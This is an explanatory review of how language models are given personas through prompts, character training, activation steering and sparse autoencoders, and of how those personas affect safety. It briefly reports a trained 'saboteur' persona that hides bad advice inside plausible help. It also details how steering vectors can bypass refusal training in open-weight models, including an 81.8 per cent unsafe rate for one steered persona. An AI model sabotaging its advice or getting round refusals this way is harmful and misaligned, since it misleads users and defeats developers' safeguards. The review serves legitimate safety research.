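# Steering language models to emulate personas and psychological traits: uses and risks

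## How a model is given a persona

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies turn it into a chatbot by training it to continue conversations in the voice of a helpful assistant. That assistant is already a persona, meaning the character a model presents in a conversation, with its traits, tone and apparent values. Developers and researchers can replace it with another. Some want a companion or a tutor with a recognisable manner, others want stand-ins for customers or survey respondents, and many want to study how a model comes to flatter or bully people. Persona control means deliberately setting a model's persona, by any technique.

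Training a model to adopt a persona can change how it phrases a refusal without changing what it refuses. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download, to take on eleven different characters. When asked "Where can I buy steroids?", the original model replies "I can't help with that." The sarcastic copy told the user "you must be planning on becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger or something" and recommended legal supplements. The poetic copy spoke of how "rivers carve stone not just with force but with patient persistence". Neither named a seller. But a persona can also change the content of a model's answers, as with another of the eleven, a saboteur that hides bad advice inside plausible help.

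### Instruction, training and activation steering

The easiest way to give a model a persona is to write instructions describing it and place them before the conversation. Developers call these instructions a system prompt when they come from whoever runs the service, and the user normally does not see them. They may be a single line ("You are a pirate") or several pages long. The model itself does not change, and the persona lasts only as long as the instructions remain part of the input.

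Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that are fixed before anyone uses it, so that the persona appears without any instruction. The large AI companies shape their assistants this way and call it character training, but they leave most details unpublished. Maiya and colleagues built an open version. They first write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model is given the constitution as an instruction and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the parameters to make the in-character answers more probable and the other answers less probable. Next, the model writes 10,000 descriptions of its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers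 train it further on these texts.

Activation steering changes a model's computation as it runs, without changing the instructions or the parameters. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can read and alter the activations between layers. To steer the model towards a trait, they add a list of numbers associated with that trait to the activations.

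Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly each kind of persona holds by appending requests to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then having a classifier predict which of the eleven characters each reply came from. Models given a persona by system prompt easily reverted to the usual assistant. Steered personas held up much better in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Trained personas did best on average. The trained models also wrote more coherently. A judge model chose their answers over steered ones in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, and over prompted ones in about 90 per cent for Llama and Qwen but only 57 per cent for Gemma. The three models are small, and the researchers concede that using models as classifier and judge may introduce bias and circularity. The order of robustness is still what one would expect, since a later instruction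 competes directly with an earlier one but is less able to override altered parameters.

### Traits and questionnaires

Many of the personas researchers ask for come from psychology. A psychological construct is a quality, such as extraversion or empathy, that psychologists define and measure indirectly, by inferring it from what a person does or reports. The constructs in the Big Five, the standard description of personality, are openness (curiosity and interest in new experiences), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood).

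Psychologists measure the Big Five personality traits with questionnaires such as the 44-statement Big Five Inventory and the 300-statement IPIP-NEO. The IPIP-NEO has sixty statements for each trait, and agreeing with some of them lowers the trait score, which identifies people who agree with everything. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses the IPIP-NEO to check whether a persona prompt has changed the intended trait.

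Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, worked out how to give a personality questionnaire to a model. Each prompt contains a short invented biography, one statement ("I value cooperation over competition") and a scale from 1, "very inaccurate", to 5, "very accurate". The researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "1", "2" and so on as the next piece of text, and take the most probable as its answer. Each statement comes in a fresh prompt, so no answer can influence the next. Varying the biographies and the wording gave 1,250 sets of answers per model, enough to run the tests psychologists use on a new questionnaire. These tests include reliability, which is whether statements about the same trait get consistent answers, and construct validity, which is whether a trait's score rises and falls with other measures of that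 trait and stays distinct from measures of different ones. The larger models with instruction training passed. The researchers could also shift scores by instruction, using 104 adjectives and nine levels per trait, and the shift carried over into social media posts the models wrote. They sensibly called the result "synthetic" personality throughout.

*FATE-5* (2026) notes, however, that the scores vary with the wording of the prompt and the format of the answer, and that well-known questionnaires may be in the models' training data. More seriously, the scores may not predict behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in twelve open models and found that the two did not match. The questionnaire might have caused the mismatch, since even in people a Big Five score correlates only weakly with any single act, rarely above 0.20 on a scale where 1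 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, separated these explanations. They gave eleven models a questionnaire and then a task in the same conversation, such as a card game with risky choices or a test of yielding to a group. Answers to questions about the specific behaviour being tested ("I intend to flip cards carefully") correlated with that behaviour at 0.40, about the level found in people. This figure excludes a test of implicit bias, where the theory predicts no such match. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour on the same tasks at 0.07 at most, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Persona prompts made questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations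 but did not make behaviour more predictable.

Human traits may be the wrong vocabulary for chatbots. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this idea by writing 300 statements about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers of 25 models fell into five stable factors, and the questionnaire was excellent by the internal standards of psychometrics. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings correlated with the models' self-descriptions at 0.09 on average. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's answers described it as slightly less guarded than the average model, while the human raters found it much more guarded. Wordiness was the only factor with a fair match, at 0.40, and that estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 25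 models.

When a model scores high on agreeableness after being told to be agreeable, the score shows that it can emulate agreeableness on a questionnaire. It does not show that the model has a lasting disposition that would appear in other situations, let alone that it feels anything. The same caution applies when a steered model scores high on sadism, because the score measures only what the model writes and chooses.

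### From a description to a persona vector

Activation steering requires a list of numbers that represents a trait. The best-known method for finding one appears in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which presents a paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) traces the method to Turner and colleagues, who in 2023 subtracted a model's activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt, and to Rimsky and colleagues, who in 2024 averaged the differences over many hand-written pairs. Chen and colleagues automated the writing of the prompts, so a person supplies only the trait's name and a description of it.

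A language model writes contrasting prompts from the description. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reused this procedure in *Steer Like the LLM* with five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, and forty questions that could reveal the trait, half for building the vector and half for testing it. They paired every instruction with each of the twenty questions for building the vector, which made a hundred prompts for the trait and a hundred for its opposite, and the model answered each prompt ten times. In an example for the trait "evil" from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), the model in character is asked about a neighbour's lost wallet full of money and recommends keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty.

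A judge model then scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard the failures, such as answers that stayed kind under an instruction to be evil. For each remaining answer, they record the activations at one chosen layer and average them over all the answer's tokens. They then average the results separately for answers with the trait and answers without it, which gives two lists of numbers. The difference between these lists is the persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. Because both sets of answers respond to the same questions, subtracting largely cancels what they have in common, such as subject matter and grammar, and leaves what the instructions changed.

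To steer, one adds the vector to the activations while the model writes:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, v is the persona vector, and h' is the altered list passed to the next layer. The steering strength, α, is the number the vector is multiplied by before it is added. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Suppose a model has only three activations per token (real models have thousands). They average (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in answers with the trait and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) in answers without it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (0.8, −0.2, 0). The third number is 0 because its average is the same with or without the trait. If the activations for the current token in a new answer are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and α = 2, adding αv = (1.6, −0.4, 0) gives (1.9, −0.1, 0.3). With α = −1, the activations shift in the opposite direction, to (−0.5,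 0.5, 0.3).

The effect of a steering strength of 2 depends on the length of the vector and the size of the activations at the steered layer, so the number can't be interpreted on its own. *Persona Matters* (2026) treats 2 as a moderate value, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues go up to 200 to test extreme steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid the problem by expressing strength as a fraction of the typical size of the activations.

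Chen and colleagues tried the method on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chiefly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The models talked about unethical acts when the evil vector was added, fawned on the user with the sycophancy vector, and invented information with the hallucination vector. They had not been instructed to do so during these tests, which suggests that the vectors cause the traits rather than merely accompany them. Shorter experiments covered politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

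The same vector can also measure the trait. The reading is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in the vector. In the invented example, it is 0.18 before steering and 1.54 after. Anthropic tested system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait to varying degrees. It reports that the readings rose before the model began its answer, and so indicated which persona was coming. This was a fairly easy test, because the prompts were written to change the trait. Detecting a slow drift over a long conversation would be harder.

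The same principle can be used to screen training data. For each example in a dataset, Chen and colleagues compare the answer given with the one the model would have produced, and measure the difference along the persona vector. A large difference predicts that training on the example will strengthen the trait. They tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, by training models on the examples that scored highest, those that scored lowest and a random selection. The high-scoring examples produced more of the trait than the random ones, even after a language model had filtered out those that openly displayed it. The method also caught examples that a human reader would have missed: requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors as safeguards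 during and after training.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the origin of persona vectors in the published training snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to continue ordinary text, before it is trained to be an assistant. Vectors from those early snapshots still steered the finished chatbot, and most of the pattern recurred in a second model, Apertus-8B. Assistant training therefore seems to make some characters more likely to appear and others less likely, without removing the unwanted ones.

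The same study notes that "persona" has no precise definition in this field and that papers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". It also classifies the "evil" answers by motive. Most involved harm as a means to an end or harm for pleasure, and few involved harm out of wounded pride or conviction. A vector labelled "evil" therefore represents whatever behavior the prompts happened to elicit under that name.

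### Which behaviours steer well

Chen and colleagues chose traits that matter for safety, which leaves open how well the method works for other traits. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied it to fifty behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, always at the fifteenth layer. They sorted the behaviours into five groups: personality traits, misalignment behaviours such as deception and power-seeking, persona archetypes such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and styles such as double spacing. The misalignment group included the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, three antisocial traits that psychologists study together. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they displayed the behaviour. For comparison, Bas and Novak also prompted the same model to take on the behaviours.

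| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering had mixed results on style, managing double spacing but doing badly with capital letters. Hallucination responded most strongly, scoring over 60 points higher under steering than under instruction. Bas and Novak explain the pattern by a difference between dispositions and knowledge. Steering in a single direction can produce a disposition such as anxiety or sycophancy, which affects whatever the model writes, but it does not retrieve the facts about radium and Paris that the model needs to emulate Marie Curie.

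This explanation is appealing but not yet well established. Bas and Novak steered at a single layer and acknowledge that other behaviours might respond better at other layers. Their results also don't fully agree with one another. In a separate experiment, in which they varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, archetypes and style reached the highest peaks, while personality and misalignment peaked lower and declined sooner. Public figures came last in both experiments, so that result is the safest to rely on. The size of the gap between the two sets of examples did not predict how easily a behaviour could be steered (the correlation across the fifty behaviours was −0.045). Using more examples did help, because a vector averaged over more answers could be applied more strongly before the text became incoherent.

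In the strength experiment, most behaviours became more visible as α grew, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in a simplified model that, when α is near zero, the loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text grows with the square of α, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the loss. They found the same pattern in real models. When α is very large, the prompt stops mattering. With α = 200, the invented activations (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) become (160.3, −39.7, 0.3), which is mostly the persona vector multiplied many times. Models rescale their activations before using them, so only the proportions matter, and these are now nearly those of the vector, whatever the user asked. At that strength, the most probable next words under the "evil" vector included "horrifying", "terror"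 and "murderous", regardless of context.

Strictly speaking, their theory does not predict the decline. It predicts that single words become more probable and then less so, while the total probability of words belonging to the trait keeps rising and levels off. Bas and Novak's scores most likely fell because the text broke down, since a judge is unlikely to rate a string of repeated words as sycophantic. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also saw occasional dips, where punctuation marks displaced everything else. Maiya and colleagues give a milder example, in which a steered "sarcastic" answer about vaccines begins in capital letters and ends in a chain of hyphenated words that form no sentence.

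In Bas and Novak's trials, steering nearly matched instruction on personality traits but damaged the text. It cut average coherence to 49, compared with about 88 for instruction, and relevance to 44, compared with 79 and 82 for the two instructed models. Heyman and Vandeputte lowered the steering strength until steered answers were as coherent as instructed ones. Averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, instruction then scored between 72 and 96 in three models, while ordinary persona vectors scored between 29 and 35.

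The same paper also explains why the formula above does worse than an instruction. An instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas the formula adds the same amount everywhere. A version that learns a separate strength for each token and acts at every layer scored between 84 and 96, beating instruction by about one point in the two Llama models and by twelve in Qwen 2.5-7B. Adding a constant amount at every layer, using vectors trained to imitate the instruction's effect, did nearly as well. The weakness therefore lies in the simple method, which most persona experiments still use, and claims that steering is inherently cruder than prompting are out of date.

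### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers build a persona vector from a trait they have already named, whereas with a sparse autoencoder they start from the model's activations and name what they find afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to convert each list of activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from it. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, ideally with a meaning people can understand, such as baseball or flattery. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) argues that this sparseness suits personality traits because it separates qualities that are mixed together in the raw activations.

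Steering with a feature means setting its entry to a chosen value and letting the network rebuild the activations. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the procedure, which also adds back whatever the rebuilding lost. The net effect is again to add a multiple of one direction, but unlike in the formula for persona vectors, the amount depends on how active the feature already was. For example, if a feature is at 30 and the chosen value is 100, the procedure adds 70.

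Picking the feature is the hard part. In early results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards given concepts, sparse autoencoders scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2 with one version of the Gemma 2 model, while plain instruction scored 1.08. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features' automatic labels caused the low scores. When they matched features to human-made labels instead, they came close to the score of a light form of retraining, but instruction still did better.

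### Who can reach which control

Not everyone can use all of these methods. A user can type instructions and choose among the product's settings. An operator, meaning a business that builds a service on someone else's model, writes the system prompt, which sets the persona before the conversation starts. The provider that trained the model can do all of this, and can also train a persona into the model or steer its activations. Operators can train the model only where the provider sells training as a service.

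When a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, everyone with the hardware to run it has those last powers. The steering research described so far uses Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models of modest size because outsiders can't access the internals of the leading commercial systems to repeat it there. Bas and Novak expressly leave open whether larger models respond in the same way.

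In robustness tests by Maiya and colleagues, users who asked a model to stop pretending could often dislodge a persona set by an operator's system prompt, but had less success against one that the provider had trained in. Users of a hosted product can't access the model's activations, but anyone who holds an open-weight model can. Bas and Novak conclude that someone with this access can get around a model's safety training by adding a vector to the activations, without retraining the model.

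## What else changes when a mood or personality trait is set

An operator who makes a tutoring bot cheerful may unintentionally change whether it refuses dangerous requests, because the activations that carry a model's tone also influence refusal. Researchers have looked for such side effects by giving models emotions and Big Five traits and then testing their refusals, accuracy and fairness. Their results often depend on whether they set the persona by instruction or by steering.

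### Giving a model a mood

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) built PsySET, a set of tests for comparing ways to set an emotion or a trait. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, and they saw the same broad pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B.

The simplest instruction told the model to pretend to be a human feeling a given emotion, such as anger, guilt or pride. A "few-shot" instruction added five statements typical of that state ("You're sick of this nonsense"), and a descriptive one merged such statements into a paragraph. The researchers also trained copies of the model on emotional text and steered the original with emotion vectors, added at either every layer or only a couple of layers near the middle.

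To measure the result, the researchers adapted six tests from psychology experiments on people. The model chose its current emotion from a list, described its feelings freely and invented an emotional memory. It continued ambiguous scenes, such as a late-night text from an unknown number. It also completed word fragments ("ange_" can become "anger" or "angel") and picked ten words from a long list of pleasant and unpleasant ones. GPT-4o then named the emotion in each open-ended answer. As with personality questionnaires, a high score shows that the model expressed an emotion, not that it felt one.

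| Method (Llama 3.1 8B) | Intended emotion in open-ended answers | Intended emotion chosen from a list | Fluency, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Few-shot instruction | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Steering at a few middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Steering at every layer | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Training on emotional text | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |

Steering at every layer produced the intended emotion in 92.4 per cent of open-ended answers, the highest score of any method, but GPT-4o rated the text's coherence at 1.7 out of 5, against 4.7 for the unsteered model. The steered model also picked the intended emotion from a list only a third of the time, so it could write an angry answer and then fail to select "anger". Weaker steering at every layer kept the text readable, but the intended emotion then appeared in only 72.7 per cent of open-ended answers,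 and the model almost never chose it from the list. Banayeeanzade and colleagues count any method with a fluency score below 4 as a failure, which rules out the 92.4 per cent result.

That leaves few-shot instruction as the best usable method, but it controls intensity poorly. Words such as "slightly" and "intensely" only partly changed how strong the emotion was, whereas the effect of a vector rose steadily with its strength. Five of the researchers also compared pairs of answers themselves. Like GPT-4o, they ranked few-shot instruction first and steering at a few layers second, but by smaller margins. This is a weak check, since they were rating their own experiment and agreed with one another only moderately.

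### Whether vectors can beat prompts

Two of the PsySET researchers later reached a different conclusion about personality. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered fourteen open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters towards and away from each Big Five trait. The models answered questions about everyday situations, and GPT-5.1 scored the answers. A model would score 10 if it displayed every trait fully when steered towards it and not at all when steered away.

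Vectors outscored prompts in eleven of the fourteen models, by 3.6 to 16.4 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the main PsySET model, vectors scored 9.1 and prompts 8.7. The exceptions were all Gemma models. On Gemma 3 27B, prompts scored 9.0 and vectors 7.5, and steering hardly worked on the smallest Gemma. Combining a prompt with a vector outscored either alone in thirteen models.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Blas and colleagues searched more thoroughly for a good steering strength than the PsySET team did. The PsySET team tried a limited set of values in raw units, which are not comparable across layers. Blas and colleagues averaged the activations for statements that express a trait and, separately, for statements that express its opposite, and used half the distance between the two averages as their unit. They raised the strength one unit at a time, at every layer, until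 the text was no longer fluent, and kept the best setting for each trait and direction. They describe no comparable search for better prompts, so their comparison favoured vectors over prompts.

The two teams also built their personality vectors from different text. PsySET used a dataset in which the model says yes or no to statements about itself. Blas and colleagues tried both yes-or-no answers and full first-person statements such as "I like to see the best in others". When they compared six kinds of vector, those built from full statements had the strongest effect on open-ended answers in 89.5 per cent of cases, compared with 1.2 per cent for vectors calculated the same way from yes-or-no answers. PsySET may therefore have tested personality steering with poor vectors.

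Blas and colleagues, however, did not compare their vectors with the best known prompt. Their baseline was the descriptive paragraph, which in PsySET scored lower than few-shot instruction on emotions (84.2 against 87.3 per cent) and moved extraversion less. They also limited each answer to 64 tokens and started it with "I would", which leaves little room for errors to appear in steered text. PsySET included essays of 250 to 300 words, but the classifier used to measure personality in them was right only 61 per cent of the time on human essays with known labels, where guessing would be right about half the time.

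The two papers conflict less than their headline findings suggest. In PsySET, steering did worst on emotions, which Blas and colleagues did not test. In PsySET's extraversion results, steering at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on situational questions and essays, although prompts did better across the five traits overall.

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a third comparison, on Llama 3 8B. Vectors made by Anthropic's method averaged 9.60 out of 10, a descriptive prompt 9.43, and a prompt with a single adjective 8.39. An older steering method scored 8.20. The gap between better and worse versions of the same approach was several times larger than the gap between the best vector and the best prompt. A developer therefore has more to gain from tuning either approach properly, and from checking what else it changes, than from choosing between them.

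### Effects on other traits

Steering towards one trait can also change others. When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B towards nervousness, its nervousness score rose from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100, and its carelessness score rose from 2.8 to 18.2. Other pairs of traits were nearly independent. With an "outgoing" vector held constant, making the model more or less compassionate changed its extraversion score by at most 1.2 points.

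In one test, these side effects also added up. The inventive vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, the nervous vector alone by 7.7, and the two together by 8.4. Feng and colleagues suspect that these links reflect stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable or that outgoing people are sloppy.

Blas and colleagues compared these links between traits with those that psychologists find in people, where conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. The steered models matched the human pattern in 46 per cent of the cases the researchers could assess, and no model matched it in every case. So an operator can't rely on knowledge of human personality to predict which other traits will change.

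### Joy, anger and agreeableness

Banayeeanzade and colleagues then tested safety using TrustLLM, an existing benchmark. It covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy, ethics and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). They report the effects of joy and anger on Llama 3.1 8B in most detail.

The joyful model refused fewer harmful requests, and jailbreaks succeeded more often, whether joy was set by instruction or by steering. Joy also made the model's answers more biased and stereotyped and lowered its awareness of privacy. Companies probably want a cheerful manner more often than any other mood, and few people would think to repeat a safety test after adding it.

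Anger made the model's language more toxic, as expected, but it also made the model slightly less likely to leak private information, perhaps because angry answers were shorter and more often refusals. Anger barely changed the measures of bias, although studies of people had suggested it would increase prejudice. Either emotion made the model less likely to correct a false claim in a user's question. Both steered and prompted models did worse on ethics questions.

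Steering towards agreeableness made the model agree with stereotypes more often. A model that agrees more readily in general would score worse on any test that invites it to agree with a stereotype, so this result need not mean that the model became more prejudiced. The practical harm is similar, though, if a user presents the stereotype. Steering towards conscientiousness reduced toxicity. Training the model to be neurotic weakened its resistance to jailbreaks, while instructing it to be open improved its awareness of privacy.

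These trait effects are less certain than the effect of joy on refusal. With five traits, several methods and many tasks, some surprising differences will appear by chance, and most of the reported ones appeared with only one method.

### The same persona by instruction and by steering

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly compared three ways of setting a persona: a short description, the same description with five harmless example exchanges, and steering. Of the 25 personas they wrote, ten raise or lower one Big Five trait, ten combine several traits, four represent the Dark Triad (one for each trait and a composite), and one is neutral. The neutral persona had no steered version in the main experiment.

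Each model then received about 380 harmful requests from published safety tests, in eight areas including medicine, fraud, cybersecurity and violence. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful text, marked every answer as safe or unsafe. The unsafe response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The study covers 5,568 combinations of model, persona, method, area and repeated run.

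| Model | Neutral persona | Description | Description with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

The last three columns are averages over the 24 non-neutral personas. Steering was by far the most dangerous method on Llama, where a safety test that used only descriptions would have missed most of the danger. The order was reversed on Gemma and both Qwen models. A plain description did the most damage there, and all three models would have passed a test that used only steering.

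When personas were set by description, the rankings of which were most dangerous were largely similar across models, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.96. Careless, manipulative and psychopathic characters ranked among the most dangerous, and kind or orderly ones among the least. The wording of the description mattered as well as the traits. Li and colleagues gave their Machiavellian and narcissistic personas the same Big Five profile, but on Llama the narcissist's description led to 35.0 per cent unsafe answers and the Machiavellian's to 23.5 per cent. Steering used identical vectors for the two personas and led to 59.8 per cent unsafe answers for both.

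Li and colleagues tested a persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, which they call the Conscientious Cooperator. When they described it to Llama, the model gave unsafe answers to 3.7 per cent of the harmful requests, slightly more than with the neutral persona. When they steered Llama towards it, the rate was 81.8 per cent, the highest of any persona. The rate for the composite of all three dark traits was 66.2 per cent. The unsafe answers were coherent and well organised, so the judge's ratings were not simply errors caused by broken text.

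The exact figures are less certain because Llama Guard, an automated judge, labelled the answers. Three people labelled 100 answers and agreed well with one another, but that doesn't show whether Llama Guard's labels match theirs. On a larger sample, Llama Guard's labels matched the majority of three automated judges 90.5 per cent of the time, but Llama Guard was one of the three. Li and colleagues also classed 38 per cent of the supposedly unsafe answers about violence as refusals, so some rates are probably too high. These problems couldn't plausibly account for the difference between 4 and 82 per cent.

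### Controls for steering strength

Li and colleagues tested whether steering looked more dangerous only because it produced a stronger personality than the description did. They asked Llama 50 everyday questions and had another model rate how strongly the answers displayed the intended traits. Steered and described personas were closest on average at the steering strength the researchers had already used. At that strength, the unsafe rate for the cooperative persona was still 81.8 per cent. The careless persona was safer under steering, with an unsafe rate of 29.5 per cent, compared with 41.4 per cent under description.

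They also varied the steering strength for five of the personas. At the weakest setting, steering led to fewer unsafe answers overall than description did, but the five personas ranked in almost the reverse order (a correlation of −0.90). The cooperative persona was at least as dangerous as the careless one at every strength, so a difference in strength can't explain its reversal.

It is much less clear whether personas in general reverse. Across all 24 personas on Llama, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.37, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. There is no reversal on Gemma.

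As a further control, Li and colleagues gave Llama five harmless example exchanges and no persona, and its unsafe rate fell slightly, from 3.3 to 2.8 per cent. Examples of good behaviour therefore seem to make a model a little safer whatever the persona, which may partly explain the low rates in that column.

These controls don't address a weakness in the comparison between models. Li and colleagues steered all four models at the same nominal strength, but checked only on Llama that this strength matched the descriptions. The same nominal strength can have a large effect on one model and a barely noticeable effect on another. On Gemma, the steered personas all fell between 9.5 and 11.7 per cent, close to the 10.7 of the unsteered neutral persona. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemma's safety training withstands steering, but the figures would look the same if the vectors had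 hardly changed Gemma's persona. Settling this would require matching the strength separately on each model, as Blas and colleagues did for fluency.

Some personas also differ sharply from the averages. On Qwen3.5 9B, steering had a mild effect for most personas but led to 44.5 per cent unsafe answers for a "Competitive Achiever", compared with 10.0 per cent when the persona was described instead. The rate for the cooperative persona rose from 7.5 to 23.5 per cent on the same model. So Llama is not the only one of the four models in the table with this problem.

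### A partial geometric explanation

Li and colleagues looked for a cause in the directions of the vectors. Earlier research had identified directions in a model's activations that affect refusal, and had shown that moving the activations along one makes the model more likely to refuse, while moving them the opposite way makes it less likely. A trait vector that points partly against such a direction will therefore weaken refusal, whatever the trait means in ordinary language.

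They measured how closely each trait vector in Llama lines up with refusal, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Conscientiousness pointed away from refusal more than any other trait, at −0.13 to −0.22, and only neuroticism pointed towards it, at 0.04 to 0.10. This fits the unsafe rates for personas with one trait changed, where steering towards high conscientiousness gave one of the highest rates and steering towards high neuroticism gave the lowest. A model given a description of itself as organised and kind instead answers as such a character would, which includes refusing.

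The results for single traits on Llama also show where the explanation runs out.

| Trait | High: described | High: steered | Low: described | Low: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10.5% | 81.0% | 10.8% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4% | 77.2% | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | 5.6% | 48.0% | 20.9% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 72.3% | 11.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 62.5% |

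To steer towards the low end of a trait, Li and colleagues reversed the vector for the high end. All ten steered personas gave unsafe answers more often than the neutral one, whose rate was 3.3 per cent. The vectors' alignment with refusal can't fully explain this, because reversing a vector that weakens refusal should then strengthen it, so some of the damage must have another source. Perhaps any large enough change to Llama's activations disturbs its refusals, and the direction determines how badly.

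Steering Llama with random vectors of the same length would test this, but the study includes no such control. It does include a neutral condition when steering two other models. In that condition, 28.8 per cent of answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 9.4 per cent from QwQ-32B were unsafe. Li and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek figure to the higher steering strength they used for these two models.

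High openness is a second difficulty because it reached 81.0 per cent, almost level with the cooperative persona, even though conscientiousness points most strongly away from refusal. On Qwen3.5 9B, each trait vector points to the same side of refusal as on Llama, but steering towards high conscientiousness alone gave only 3.5 per cent unsafe answers. Li and colleagues accept that the explanation is specific to Llama and doesn't fully cover combinations of traits. They suggest using the alignment measure to decide which personas to test first.

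A further experiment tested DeepSeek and QwQ, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that reasoning gave uneven protection. Under the two prompting methods combined, 17.9 per cent of DeepSeek's answers and 15.2 per cent of QwQ's were unsafe. Steering DeepSeek toward the cooperative persona raised its rate to 60.0 per cent, while QwQ averaged 9.3 per cent under steering, with little difference between personas. QwQ's reasoning more often included reminders of a safety rule or reversals of a decision to comply, although DeepSeek's reasoning was longer. Li and colleagues found these passages by matching keywords, so they present the link between them and QwQ's safer answers as a hypothesis.

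### Careless, inventive and anxious personas

Feng and colleagues found much smaller effects in a similar test. They steered Qwen2.5 7B towards the high and low ends of each Big Five trait and gave it harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Without steering, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3 per cent of them. Steering towards inventiveness, their name for high openness, raised the rate to 29.8 per cent, and carelessness raised it to 29.1. A nervous persona lowered it to 21.1 and a conventional one to 20.5. Steering towards any of the other six personas changed it by at most 1.3 points. The larger differences, of four or five points, come from one model and were published without a margin of error, so they are at best weak evidence that these traits affect safety.

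Their explanation is that safety training blocks openly harmful traits but not risky ones that look innocent. On the same model, a vector for self-interest raised that trait's score only from 7.7 to 12.6 out of 100, while the careless vector raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8. The explanation is plausible for Qwen2.5 but doesn't hold for Llama 3 8B, where Feng and colleagues' vectors produced an antagonistic persona that scored 4.75 out of 5. Easily induced traits also aren't always dangerous, since nervousness was easy to induce and made Qwen2.5 safer.

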